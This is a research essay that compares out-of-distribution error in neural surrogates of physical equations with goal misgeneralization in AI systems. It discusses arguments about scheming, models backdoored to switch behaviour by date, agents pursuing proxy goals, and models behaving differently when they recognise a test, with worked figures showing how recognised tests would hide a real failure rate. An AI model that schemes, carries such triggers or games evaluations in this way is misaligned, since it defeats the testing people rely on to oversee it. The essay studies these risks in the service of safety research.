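Simplicity can be measured in other ways, even for ordinary networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on frequency, while earlier researchers used measures such as how close a classifier's boundaries are to straight lines. For AI goals, Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023) considers the length of the shortest program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language, and the number of parameters the network uses for the task. Carlsmith also warns against using "simple" to mean "more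 probable", which would make it true by definition that networks tend to learn simple goals, no matter which goals they learn.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length, which can at least give numerical predictions. The best rule is the one with the smallest total of

bits to describe the rule + bits to record the data, given the rule

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits of unexplained data per example, while the intended rule takes 200 bits and leaves 0.1.

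| Examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 210 |
| 900 | 290 | 290 |
| 10,000 | 3,020 | 1,200 |

The shortcut has the shorter total description when there is little data, but the intended rule does when there is plenty. The paper reports that, in experiments with partly artificial datasets, comparing description lengths accurately predicted which features networks relied on outside their training distribution. If the shortcut never fails in training, as in CoinRun, both rules leave the same amount unexplained per example, so the shortcut's total description stays 180 bits shorter however many examples there are. This would explain why a few levels with a moved coin helped where 100,000 ordinary levels did not, although nobody has measured the description length of an agent's goal.

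Ngo and colleagues suggest that a preference for simplicity could also favour general goals, since "follow instructions" may be easier to represent than "follow instructions in English". InstructGPT was trained mostly on English instructions but also followed instructions in French. Training also finds broadly harmful behaviour relatively easily, which is consistent with this suggestion. But these results show that behaviour sometimes spreads, and simplicity is only one possible explanation. Attempts to spread good behaviour often have narrow effects, which a general preference for broad goals would not predict.

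Even if training does favour simple goals, those goals might not be good ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that if feedback is nearly right, the simplest rule that fits it may be the intended behaviour without the trainers' errors. In support, it cites Burns and colleagues, who trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the mistakes. However, a simple rule can fit consistent mistakes more easily than random ones. If raters regularly reward flattery, the simplest rule that fits their feedback may include flattery.

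*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, points out that a common explanation of why networks generalize is incomplete, because it shows that training favours simple functions but not why that preference leads to correct predictions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), researchers let networks learn their own activation functions and found tasks on which the usual preference for simplicity was a disadvantage. In physics, spectral bias describes fairly well what networks learn first, but it did not explain how PINNs behave at later times. Similarly, a tendency to learn simple goals first would not necessarily determine which goal a system pursues in a new situation.

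### How agents differ from surrogates

Once researchers know that a PINN fails at later times, they can place residual points at those times, because the equation still holds there. There is no equation for the right action, so every new training example for an AI system requires a judgement from a person or another model. Those judgements can fail in the same unfamiliar cases that need them. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples with the model that scores answers in Claude's ordinary training, and this worked less well than simply checking that Claude had declined the harmful action. They suspect that the scoring model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these dilemmas.

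A surrogate usually becomes inaccurate outside its training distribution, but an agent with a misgeneralized goal stays competent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this by measuring how well their agents achieved the proxy goal, which they had never used in training. In the game with keys and chests, the levels that separated the two goals had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was collecting too many. When agents did badly at the intended goal, they generally did well at the proxy. Looking for random or clumsy behaviour is therefore a poor way to detect a misgeneralized goal, and the physical tests that detect a surrogate's inaccurate output have no direct equivalent for goals.

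An image classifier often drifts toward a constant output on unfamiliar input, but Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a language model in a situation its safety training did not cover falls back on expectations from pretraining, treating the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI character might. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, which also fits the explanation. Human concepts in the training text can therefore help or harm, depending on which ones the situation evokes.

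Agents receive feedback from the world, which surrogates usually don't. A coding agent can run its program, see an error and try again. But an agent's actions also change what it encounters next, as in the game with monsters and shields. Maier and colleagues describe the same effect in recommendation systems, where suggestions change what users do, and therefore the data. A surrogate in a rollout also produces its own inputs, but not in order to reach a goal.

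A capable agent may also detect that it is no longer in training. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, and it classified every one correctly. An agent could behave differently when it is being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence for an agent than for a surrogate, whose error at time 0.9 does not depend on whether a researcher is measuring it.

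### Counting possible goals

An AI system is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later for some other purpose. One argument for expecting scheming, which Carlsmith examines, is that a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it value good behavior for its own sake. If training selects among the goals that earn high reward, the result should therefore usually be a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that when one kind of outcome is far more numerous than another, we should expect the first unless there is a strong reason not to.

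Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, but trained networks generalize even though they can also represent bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. Some of these networks were close to the good solution that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 percent.

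Critics of the essay reply that one should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks learn addition. It can still predict a wrong goal, because the simplest goal that fits the training data may not be the intended one. One critic also replies that a schemer would do well in training whatever its final goal. It would collect the coin wherever the designer put it, so varying the levels would not correct it. The same critic accepts that such scheming is far beyond CoinRun agents.

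Evidence from physics suggests that both uses of counting are too general. The addition problems in the test were of the same kind as those in training, so solving them was interpolation. Surrogates also interpolate well, despite the vast number of possible bad solutions. Outside the training range they are often wrong, but their errors are systematic, such as continuing in a straight line, rather than those of a randomly chosen function. Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning strongly favours the generalization people want is therefore much better supported inside the training distribution than outside it.

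Belrose and Pope also use spectral bias directly. They argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. However, a small change in wording can produce a large change inside a language model. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave well or badly depending on the date they were given. In the largest models, this switch often survived later safety training. Networks can therefore be trained to change their behaviour abruptly, although the experiment does not show that they would learn to do so without such training.

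A related argument holds that schemers are simpler because training can give them whichever goal is simplest. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters this could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the total. A schemer would save even less, because it must also represent honesty to imitate it. An honest model would then need extra parameters only to select honesty as its goal. Fifty bits are enough to label any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, which at one parameter per bit is one part in 20 billion of the model.

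Whether 50 bits is negligible depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help by freeing parameters for other uses, as Carlsmith finds most plausible, the benefit of saving 50 bits is tiny. If each additional bit halved a goal's probability, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith also notes that a strong preference for the simplest goal could produce a model that wants to maximize hydrogen, even if its training involved only gold coins. In the known cases of goal misgeneralization, agents instead learned goals that had been correlated with reward in training, such as running to the wall or collecting keys.

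### Do abilities or goals generalize further?

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that AI systems' abilities will at some point generalize far beyond their training but their good behaviour will not. Many different kinds of training push a system toward accurate reasoning and planning, because these are useful for almost any purpose, but no similar pressure pushes it toward the purpose its designers intended. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans can now build rockets, but they also invented contraception and show little interest in having as many descendants as possible.

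*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) calls physics and logic an "omnipresent supervisor" of abilities and illustrates the argument with an example. Suppose a model has learned from biased data that the answer to a logarithm problem usually starts with a 2. If it uses a wrong answer to design a bridge, the calculation will conflict with other facts, and the model can find and correct its mistake. Now suppose flawed feedback has taught the model to make users dependent on it. The model may notice this tendency, but no outside fact would show that it is an error, and the model would judge it by the values it already has.

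The heat equation always governs the temperature of a rod, but a physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to satisfy it only at the residual points, where violations of the equation are penalized. Similarly, reality corrects a system's abilities only if the system encounters the consequences of its errors and can respond to them. Most surrogate models don't meet this condition, but a coding agent that tests its work does. This feedback is a good reason to expect the abilities of such agents to recover from small errors, but not to expect all abilities to generalize.

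Ngo and colleagues add that some unintended goals may be hard to remove with varied training. Acquiring resources helps with a wide range of tasks, so a system could be rewarded for it almost everywhere and come to pursue it for its own sake. In physics, training on a wider range of cases usually breaks a misleading correlation, but not if the correlation holds in every case.

Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often build a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, by adding a small component to a much larger network. Training text also contains an enormous amount of discussion of human values. A system that is unsure whether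 an outcome is good can treat it as bad, while uncertainty about how to act is harder to handle.

The usual reply is that a system can judge values correctly without being guided by them. Soares says in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way, and the orbit network showed that such a gap is possible. Millidge also acknowledges that a system that optimizes against a reward model may find outcomes that the reward model wrongly scores as good. Experiments on image classifiers support Millidge's point about caution only in part. The program that could decline to answer did so more often as images became noisier, but adversarial images pushed networks away from their cautious default.

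Belrose and Pope question whether an AI system has a goal separate from its behaviour. In their view, it learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and "goal" is a convenient summary of them. They imagine a hospital planner that generates operation plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit, according to a learned classifier. If the planner has a very large number of plans to choose from, they expect it to pick an absurd one, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than a clever plot to blackmail the administrators. That would be a loss of competence, like most surrogate failures. But CoinRun shows that habits can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong outcome competently, whether or not it represents a goal internally.

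*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that millions of people use AI systems in situations absent from training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. This supports optimism about ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about situations of a different kind. Similarly, a weather model's success with local heat records did not show that it could forecast a class of storm missing from its training data.

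*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people keep checking an AI system's behaviour as its abilities grow, they correct both its abilities and its values. If it learns mostly on its own, feedback from the world corrects its abilities but may leave its values unchanged. Weather and climate models differ in a similar way. A weather model restarts from new observations every few hours, so its errors have little time to build up, while a climate model has to run for decades without new observations.

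## Can behaviour in new conditions be predicted in advance?

Researchers can often tell that a neural surrogate's prediction is wrong without knowing the true solution, and in simple cases they can calculate the size of the error in advance. Most of these methods rely on the governing equation. Forecasts of AI systems' propensities have no such equation to rely on, and their record is weaker. Ordinary testing also has a limit that more tests of the same kind do not remove.

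### Adding up the error at each frequency

The measure of spectral shift that Fesser and colleagues used for PINNs requires the true solution at later times. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) instead uses the spectrum of the input, which is known from the start. Dong and Cheng study Poisson's equation on a square whose opposite edges are joined. For example, the input could be a pattern of heating and cooling, and the output would be the final temperature.

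To solve this equation, one multiplies each wave in the input by 1/λ, where λ grows with the square of the wave's frequency. Dong and Cheng built a surrogate that also multiplies each wave by a number, h(λ), but learns these numbers in training. If fᵢ is the amplitude of wave i in the input, the surrogate's error is exactly

error² = Σ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² fᵢ²

This is the error in the slope of the solution rather than in its value. The term in brackets depends only on the trained network, and fᵢ depends only on the new input, so the sum can be computed without knowing the true solution.

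Suppose the input contains two waves, with λ = 1 and λ = 16. The correct multipliers are 1 and 0.0625, and the network has learned 0.99 and 0.0425. An amplitude of 1 in the slow wave adds 1 × 0.01² = 0.0001 to the squared error, and the same amplitude in the fast wave adds 16 × 0.02² = 0.0064.

| Input | Slow wave | Fast wave | Predicted error | Share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly slow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
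| Mostly fast | 0.1 | 1 | 0.080 | 30% |

Both inputs contain the same waves and have the same overall size, but the network's relative error is more than twenty times as large on the second. A test set of mostly slow inputs would not reveal this larger error.

When Dong and Cheng changed only the mix of frequencies within the training range, the correlation between predicted and actual error was 1.000. The prediction came from an exact formula, so this result confirms the calculation but is not independent evidence. When they added frequencies above the training range, a prediction based only on the frequencies within that range had a correlation of 0.31 with the error. The size of the part of the input above it had a correlation of 0.94, which is high enough to rank inputs by risk but not to give the size of the error.

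The conditions were very favourable for prediction. The method needs the correct multiplier at every frequency, and anyone who has those multipliers can solve this equation without a network. The surrogate also treats each wave separately. A standard FNO mixes frequencies, so its error on one wave can depend on which other waves are present. For harder equations, researchers would first have to measure the network's errors against a solver, and there might be no simple sum that describes those errors.

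### Distance from the training inputs

A cruder forecast uses only the distance between new inputs and training inputs. In *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained DeepONets on 1,000 random functions of a given smoothness and tested them on smoother and rougher ones. The error was below 1 percent on functions of the same smoothness, stayed small on smoother functions and grew on rougher ones. *Operator Learning for Consolidation* (2025) reports the same increase on rougher inputs for a DeepONet that models soil consolidation.

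Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between the two collections of functions using the 2-Wasserstein distance, W, which is roughly how much one would have to change one collection to turn it into the other. On rougher inputs, the error grew in proportion to W^1.7 for a simple integration task and to W^1.9 or W^2.1 for two versions of a diffusion–reaction equation. Doubling the distance therefore multiplied the error by 3.2 to 4.3.

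A rule fitted to one equation may not hold for another. On an equation for a quantity carried along by a flow, the average error rose from 8.8 to 25.6 percent as the distance rose from 0.46 to 0.97, so error grew as the distance to the power of only about 1.4. The distance is also the same for a shift from smooth to rough as for one from rough to smooth, yet only one of these shifts did much harm.

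If the new inputs are too far from the training inputs, a few measurements of the new solution can help. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepONet on such measurements together with its original training data. They compared this method with Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth surface to the measurements without a pretrained network. The table gives average errors on rougher inputs for the diffusion–reaction equation.

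| Information about the new solution | Fine-tuned DeepONet | Surface fitted to measurements alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | – |
| 20 measurements | 4.6% | 34.5% |
| 100 measurements | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 200 measurements | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| The governing equation | 0.3% | – |

The pretrained network helped most when measurements were scarce. With 200 measurements, it was better to ignore the network. Fine-tuning on the governing equation gave the smallest error, but this amounts to training a PINN for each new input, starting from the DeepONet's weights. To get that error, the researchers also chose the training settings that gave the lowest true error, which a user without the solution could not do.

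### The residual as an alarm

The residual can help show which directions of shift are unsafe. Zhu and colleagues propose recording a surrogate's average residual on familiar inputs, ε₀, and treating a prediction as unsafe if its residual exceeds αε₀, for a user-chosen α. In their diffusion–reaction test, the residual stayed close to ε₀ on familiar and smoother inputs and rose far above it on rougher ones. *NeuroForge* (2026) also found that the residual reliably detected errors under distribution shift in surrogates for airflow around wings.

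The residual can fail as a warning sign. *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026) trained an FNO on 125 water waves from a family that ranges from gentle to very steep, and withheld the ten waves at one end. In one comparison, the error was 5.3 times as large on the withheld waves as on familiar ones, but the residual was only 1.05 times as large. This may be because every wave in the family obeys the same equations, so a network that returns a slightly different wave from the one requested can still satisfy them almost perfectly. This residual also does not measure errors in the starting shape.

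Some equations also respond weakly to certain errors, so a prediction with a larger error can have a smaller residual. For example, if the residual contains 0.01 times one part of the error and the whole of another, an error of 1 in the first part produces a residual of 0.01, while an error of 0.1 in the second produces a residual of 0.1. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) gives an example from the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations. As one method refined its solution, the residual kept falling while the true error rose.

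Researchers have tried to make the residual a more reliable warning of error in two ways. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) constructs a residual that stays roughly proportional to the true error. The other approach subtracts the residual that even a good conventional solution has because it is computed on a grid. If the surrogate's residual is 0.05 and the conventional solution's is 0.04, the part due to the surrogate is √(0.05² − 0.04²) = 0.03. This correction is useful for checking the method, but it requires the conventional solution that the surrogate was meant to replace.

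Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, use the residual to estimate the error in the network's prediction. They approximate the residual as a straight line near the prediction and calculate how far the prediction would have to move for the residual to reach zero. For example, if the equation is u² = 4, whose positive solution is 2, the residual at a prediction u is u² − 4 and its slope is 2u, so the estimated error is (4 − u²)/(2u).

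| Prediction | True error | Estimated error | Mistake in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Singh and colleagues proved that, under smoothness and stability conditions, the average mistake in the estimate is at most a constant times the average squared error. The estimate is therefore very accurate when errors are small and least reliable when they are large, as they tend to be in extrapolation.

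They then trained a second model to predict these estimated errors and used it to correct the surrogate. On their three problems, the corrected surrogate agreed better with conventional solutions than an uncorrected one that used twice as many full simulations. But the second model trains on inputs from the same distribution as the surrogate's, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a grader that checks its behaviour against written rules. By analogy, the standing waves suggest that an answer could satisfy every rule the grader checks and still be the right answer for a different situation.

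### Disagreement within an ensemble

Disagreement between networks can also reveal errors, and checking for it doesn't require knowing the equation. If several networks fit the same training data but give different answers to a new input, at least some of them must be wrong. In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) trained FNOs on the heat equation with diffusivities from 1 to 5 and tested them at 7 to 8. They scored several methods on how closely the estimated uncertainty followed the actual error (lower is better). An ensemble of separately trained networks scored 0.05, while methods that used a single trained network scored about 0.8 and gave narrow ranges that did not contain the true temperature.

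Mouli and colleagues examined the ten networks of an ensemble to see why their outputs differed on unfamiliar inputs. The networks processed every input differently until the last layer. Training had made the last layers produce the same correct answer on familiar inputs, but their outputs still differed on unfamiliar ones.

Training ten networks takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also gave a single network several outputs and used training that rewarded differences between them. The resulting uncertainty estimates tracked the error 2 to 70 times as well as those from other methods that need little computation. The researchers used these estimates to decide where to adjust a prediction so that it obeyed a conservation law, which improved accuracy outside the training range by up to 34 percent.

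Disagreement between networks reveals only the errors they do not share. For example, the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues retrained all did badly on pixelated photographs.

### Choosing a model without the answers

Engineers often know which designs they will want to simulate next but do not have the results, so they have to choose a surrogate without measuring its error on those designs. Shikhman found that low error on familiar data is a poor guide to error on new data. The best time to stop training can also differ between the two. When Zhu and colleagues trained DeepONets for longer, error started to rise sooner on rougher inputs than on familiar ones.

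Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSHIFT*, tested ways of making this choice on simulations of hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. One of them, importance weighting, reweights the errors on familiar data to match the new inputs:

expected error on new inputs = average over familiar inputs of β(x) × error(x)

where β(x) is how common input x is in the new conditions divided by how common it is in the old ones. Suppose 90 percent of the familiar sheets are thin, with an error of 0.02, and 10 percent are thick, with an error of 0.10. The average error is 0.028. If half of the new sheets will be thick, thick sheets get a weight of 5 and thin ones a weight of 0.56, and the forecast rises to 0.06.

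The formula fails if the familiar data contain no thick sheets, because calculating β would require dividing by zero. The benchmark has this problem, since its familiar and new designs come from separate ranges of the main parameter. Any estimate of β there has to assume some similarity between the two ranges.

Setinek and colleagues found that no selection method was best across all tasks and architectures in 1,508 training runs. They judge the choice of model to matter about as much as the techniques they used to adapt surrogates to new designs. Overall error could also fall while error in the quantity engineers use rose. In sheet metal forming, adaptation reduced the best surrogate's overall error from 0.072 to 0.055 but raised its error in that quantity, the stress through the middle of the sheet, from 0.032 to 0.132.

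### Forecasting propensities

Researchers could withhold a whole category of situations from an AI system's training and then test the system on it, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. For example, a developer might remove every training conversation in which a user asks for help with something that would harm a third party. The developer could then train a second system with the same number of conversations removed at random, to check whether any change came from the missing category or just from having less data. Withholding is realistic only for the later stages of training, because pretraining text contains examples of nearly everything.

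Existing experiments come close to this design when they test a fine-tuned model only on questions from outside the field of its training data. Their results can be used to forecast how a training method will generalize, but each category counts as only one observation, however many times it is tested. If a system behaves well in ten withheld categories, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail in less than 26 percent of similar categories, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05.

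It takes less compute to fine-tune a copy of the model on a few examples that several rules fit equally well, then check which rule the copy follows elsewhere. The inductive bias probe does this with randomly labelled data, and the conversations about cheese did it for values. Scores on the probe tracked accuracy closely on some Othello tasks but only loosely on others. Language models also differ widely in how much the same bad advice changes them, so a trial run on one model poorly predicts how another will change. Fine-tuning can also destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, as it did in the orbit network.

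Researchers could reproduce the ensemble method by training many copies of a model with different random seeds. If the copies behave differently in some situation, training left the behaviour there undetermined, and researchers can detect this without knowing which behaviour is right. Rare outcomes would take many copies to find. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a preference as rare as the one-in-512 case in the coloured maze, a researcher would have to train about 1,530 agents. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model would be too expensive, so developers could use several seeds only in fine-tuning, and those copies would share any errors from their common pretraining.

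Forecasts can also use a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as a tendency to flatter. It collects the model's internal activity in answers that show the trait and in answers that do not, and takes the difference:

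persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Moving the activity along this vector strengthens the trait, and moving it the other way suppresses it. One can also monitor the model, for instance during fine-tuning, by measuring how far its activity already lies in that direction. Later researchers extracted two vectors for each of the five standard dimensions of human personality, one for each extreme, and found they could combine traits by adding vectors.

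Predicting behaviour in new situations from the vector is harder, because its direction comes from the situations used to extract it and the model may represent the trait differently in others. If language models' features shrink on unfamiliar inputs, as those of image classifiers often do, a weak reading could mean that the input is unfamiliar rather than that the trait is absent. A vector also covers only a trait that somebody thought to describe. For example, strengthening honesty in the model trained on risky financial advice did not remove its other misbehaviour. Predicting behaviour from a model's internals has already failed in CoinRun, where the critic's estimates wrongly suggested that the agent would stop at the end wall.

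### What 3,000 clean tests show

Most forecasts of AI behaviour still come from testing. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests, drawn at random from the situations of interest, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. A model that handles a million requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times daily within that limit.

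The bound holds only for situations like those tested. If 2 percent of real use is of a kind the tests left out, the results do not rule out failure in every such case. The overall bound is then

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

More tests of the same kind barely reduce it.

| Tests without a failure | All use is of a tested kind | 0.1% untested | 2% untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 2.10% |
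| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 2.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 2.00% |

A few tests of the missing kind help far more. If the developer adds 300 of them and again sees no failure, the overall bound falls to about 0.15 percent, even after allowing for the uncertainty in the two estimates it now combines. But it is hard to know which kind is missing. Importance weighting has the same problem, because no weight can make up for a category with no examples.

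The 2.1 percent is a worst case rather than a forecast, since the model may behave just as well in the untested situations. Knowledge of how it generalizes could justify a lower figure. For a surrogate, that knowledge might come from the residual or a measured relation between distance and error. For an AI system, it would have to come from experiments like those with withheld categories, which so far support only loose estimates.

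### Models that recognize a test

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This is safe for a surrogate, but a language model can behave differently when its input contains signs that the situation is artificial, such as a fictional company or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave.

Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of real cases but never fails in a test it recognizes. The table shows what a developer would see in 3,000 tests.

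| Share of tests recognized | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | almost zero |
| 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

If the model recognized 99 percent of the tests as tests, the developer would probably see no failures and conclude that the failure rate was below 0.1 percent, when it was actually 1 percent. Running more tests would eventually expose the problem unless the model recognized all of them. The models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to change their behaviour according to the date are an extreme case, because no test that mentions only safe dates would reveal the change.

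This can happen without a hidden plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on a test that resembled its training may show only that it had learned how to act in such scenarios. Recognition could also make a model look worse than it is, if it treats a staged dilemma as the start of a dramatic story, as Kutasov and colleagues suggest, but would not do so in ordinary work.

Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real use, with the same tools, documents and untidy details. This works less well for the rare and dangerous situations that matter most, because there are few real records to copy. Developers can also add or remove signs of a test while keeping the task the same and compare the model's behaviour. A difference would show that ordinary test scores are misleading. If there is no difference, either the signs do not matter or the model relies on other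 signs that the developers did not change.
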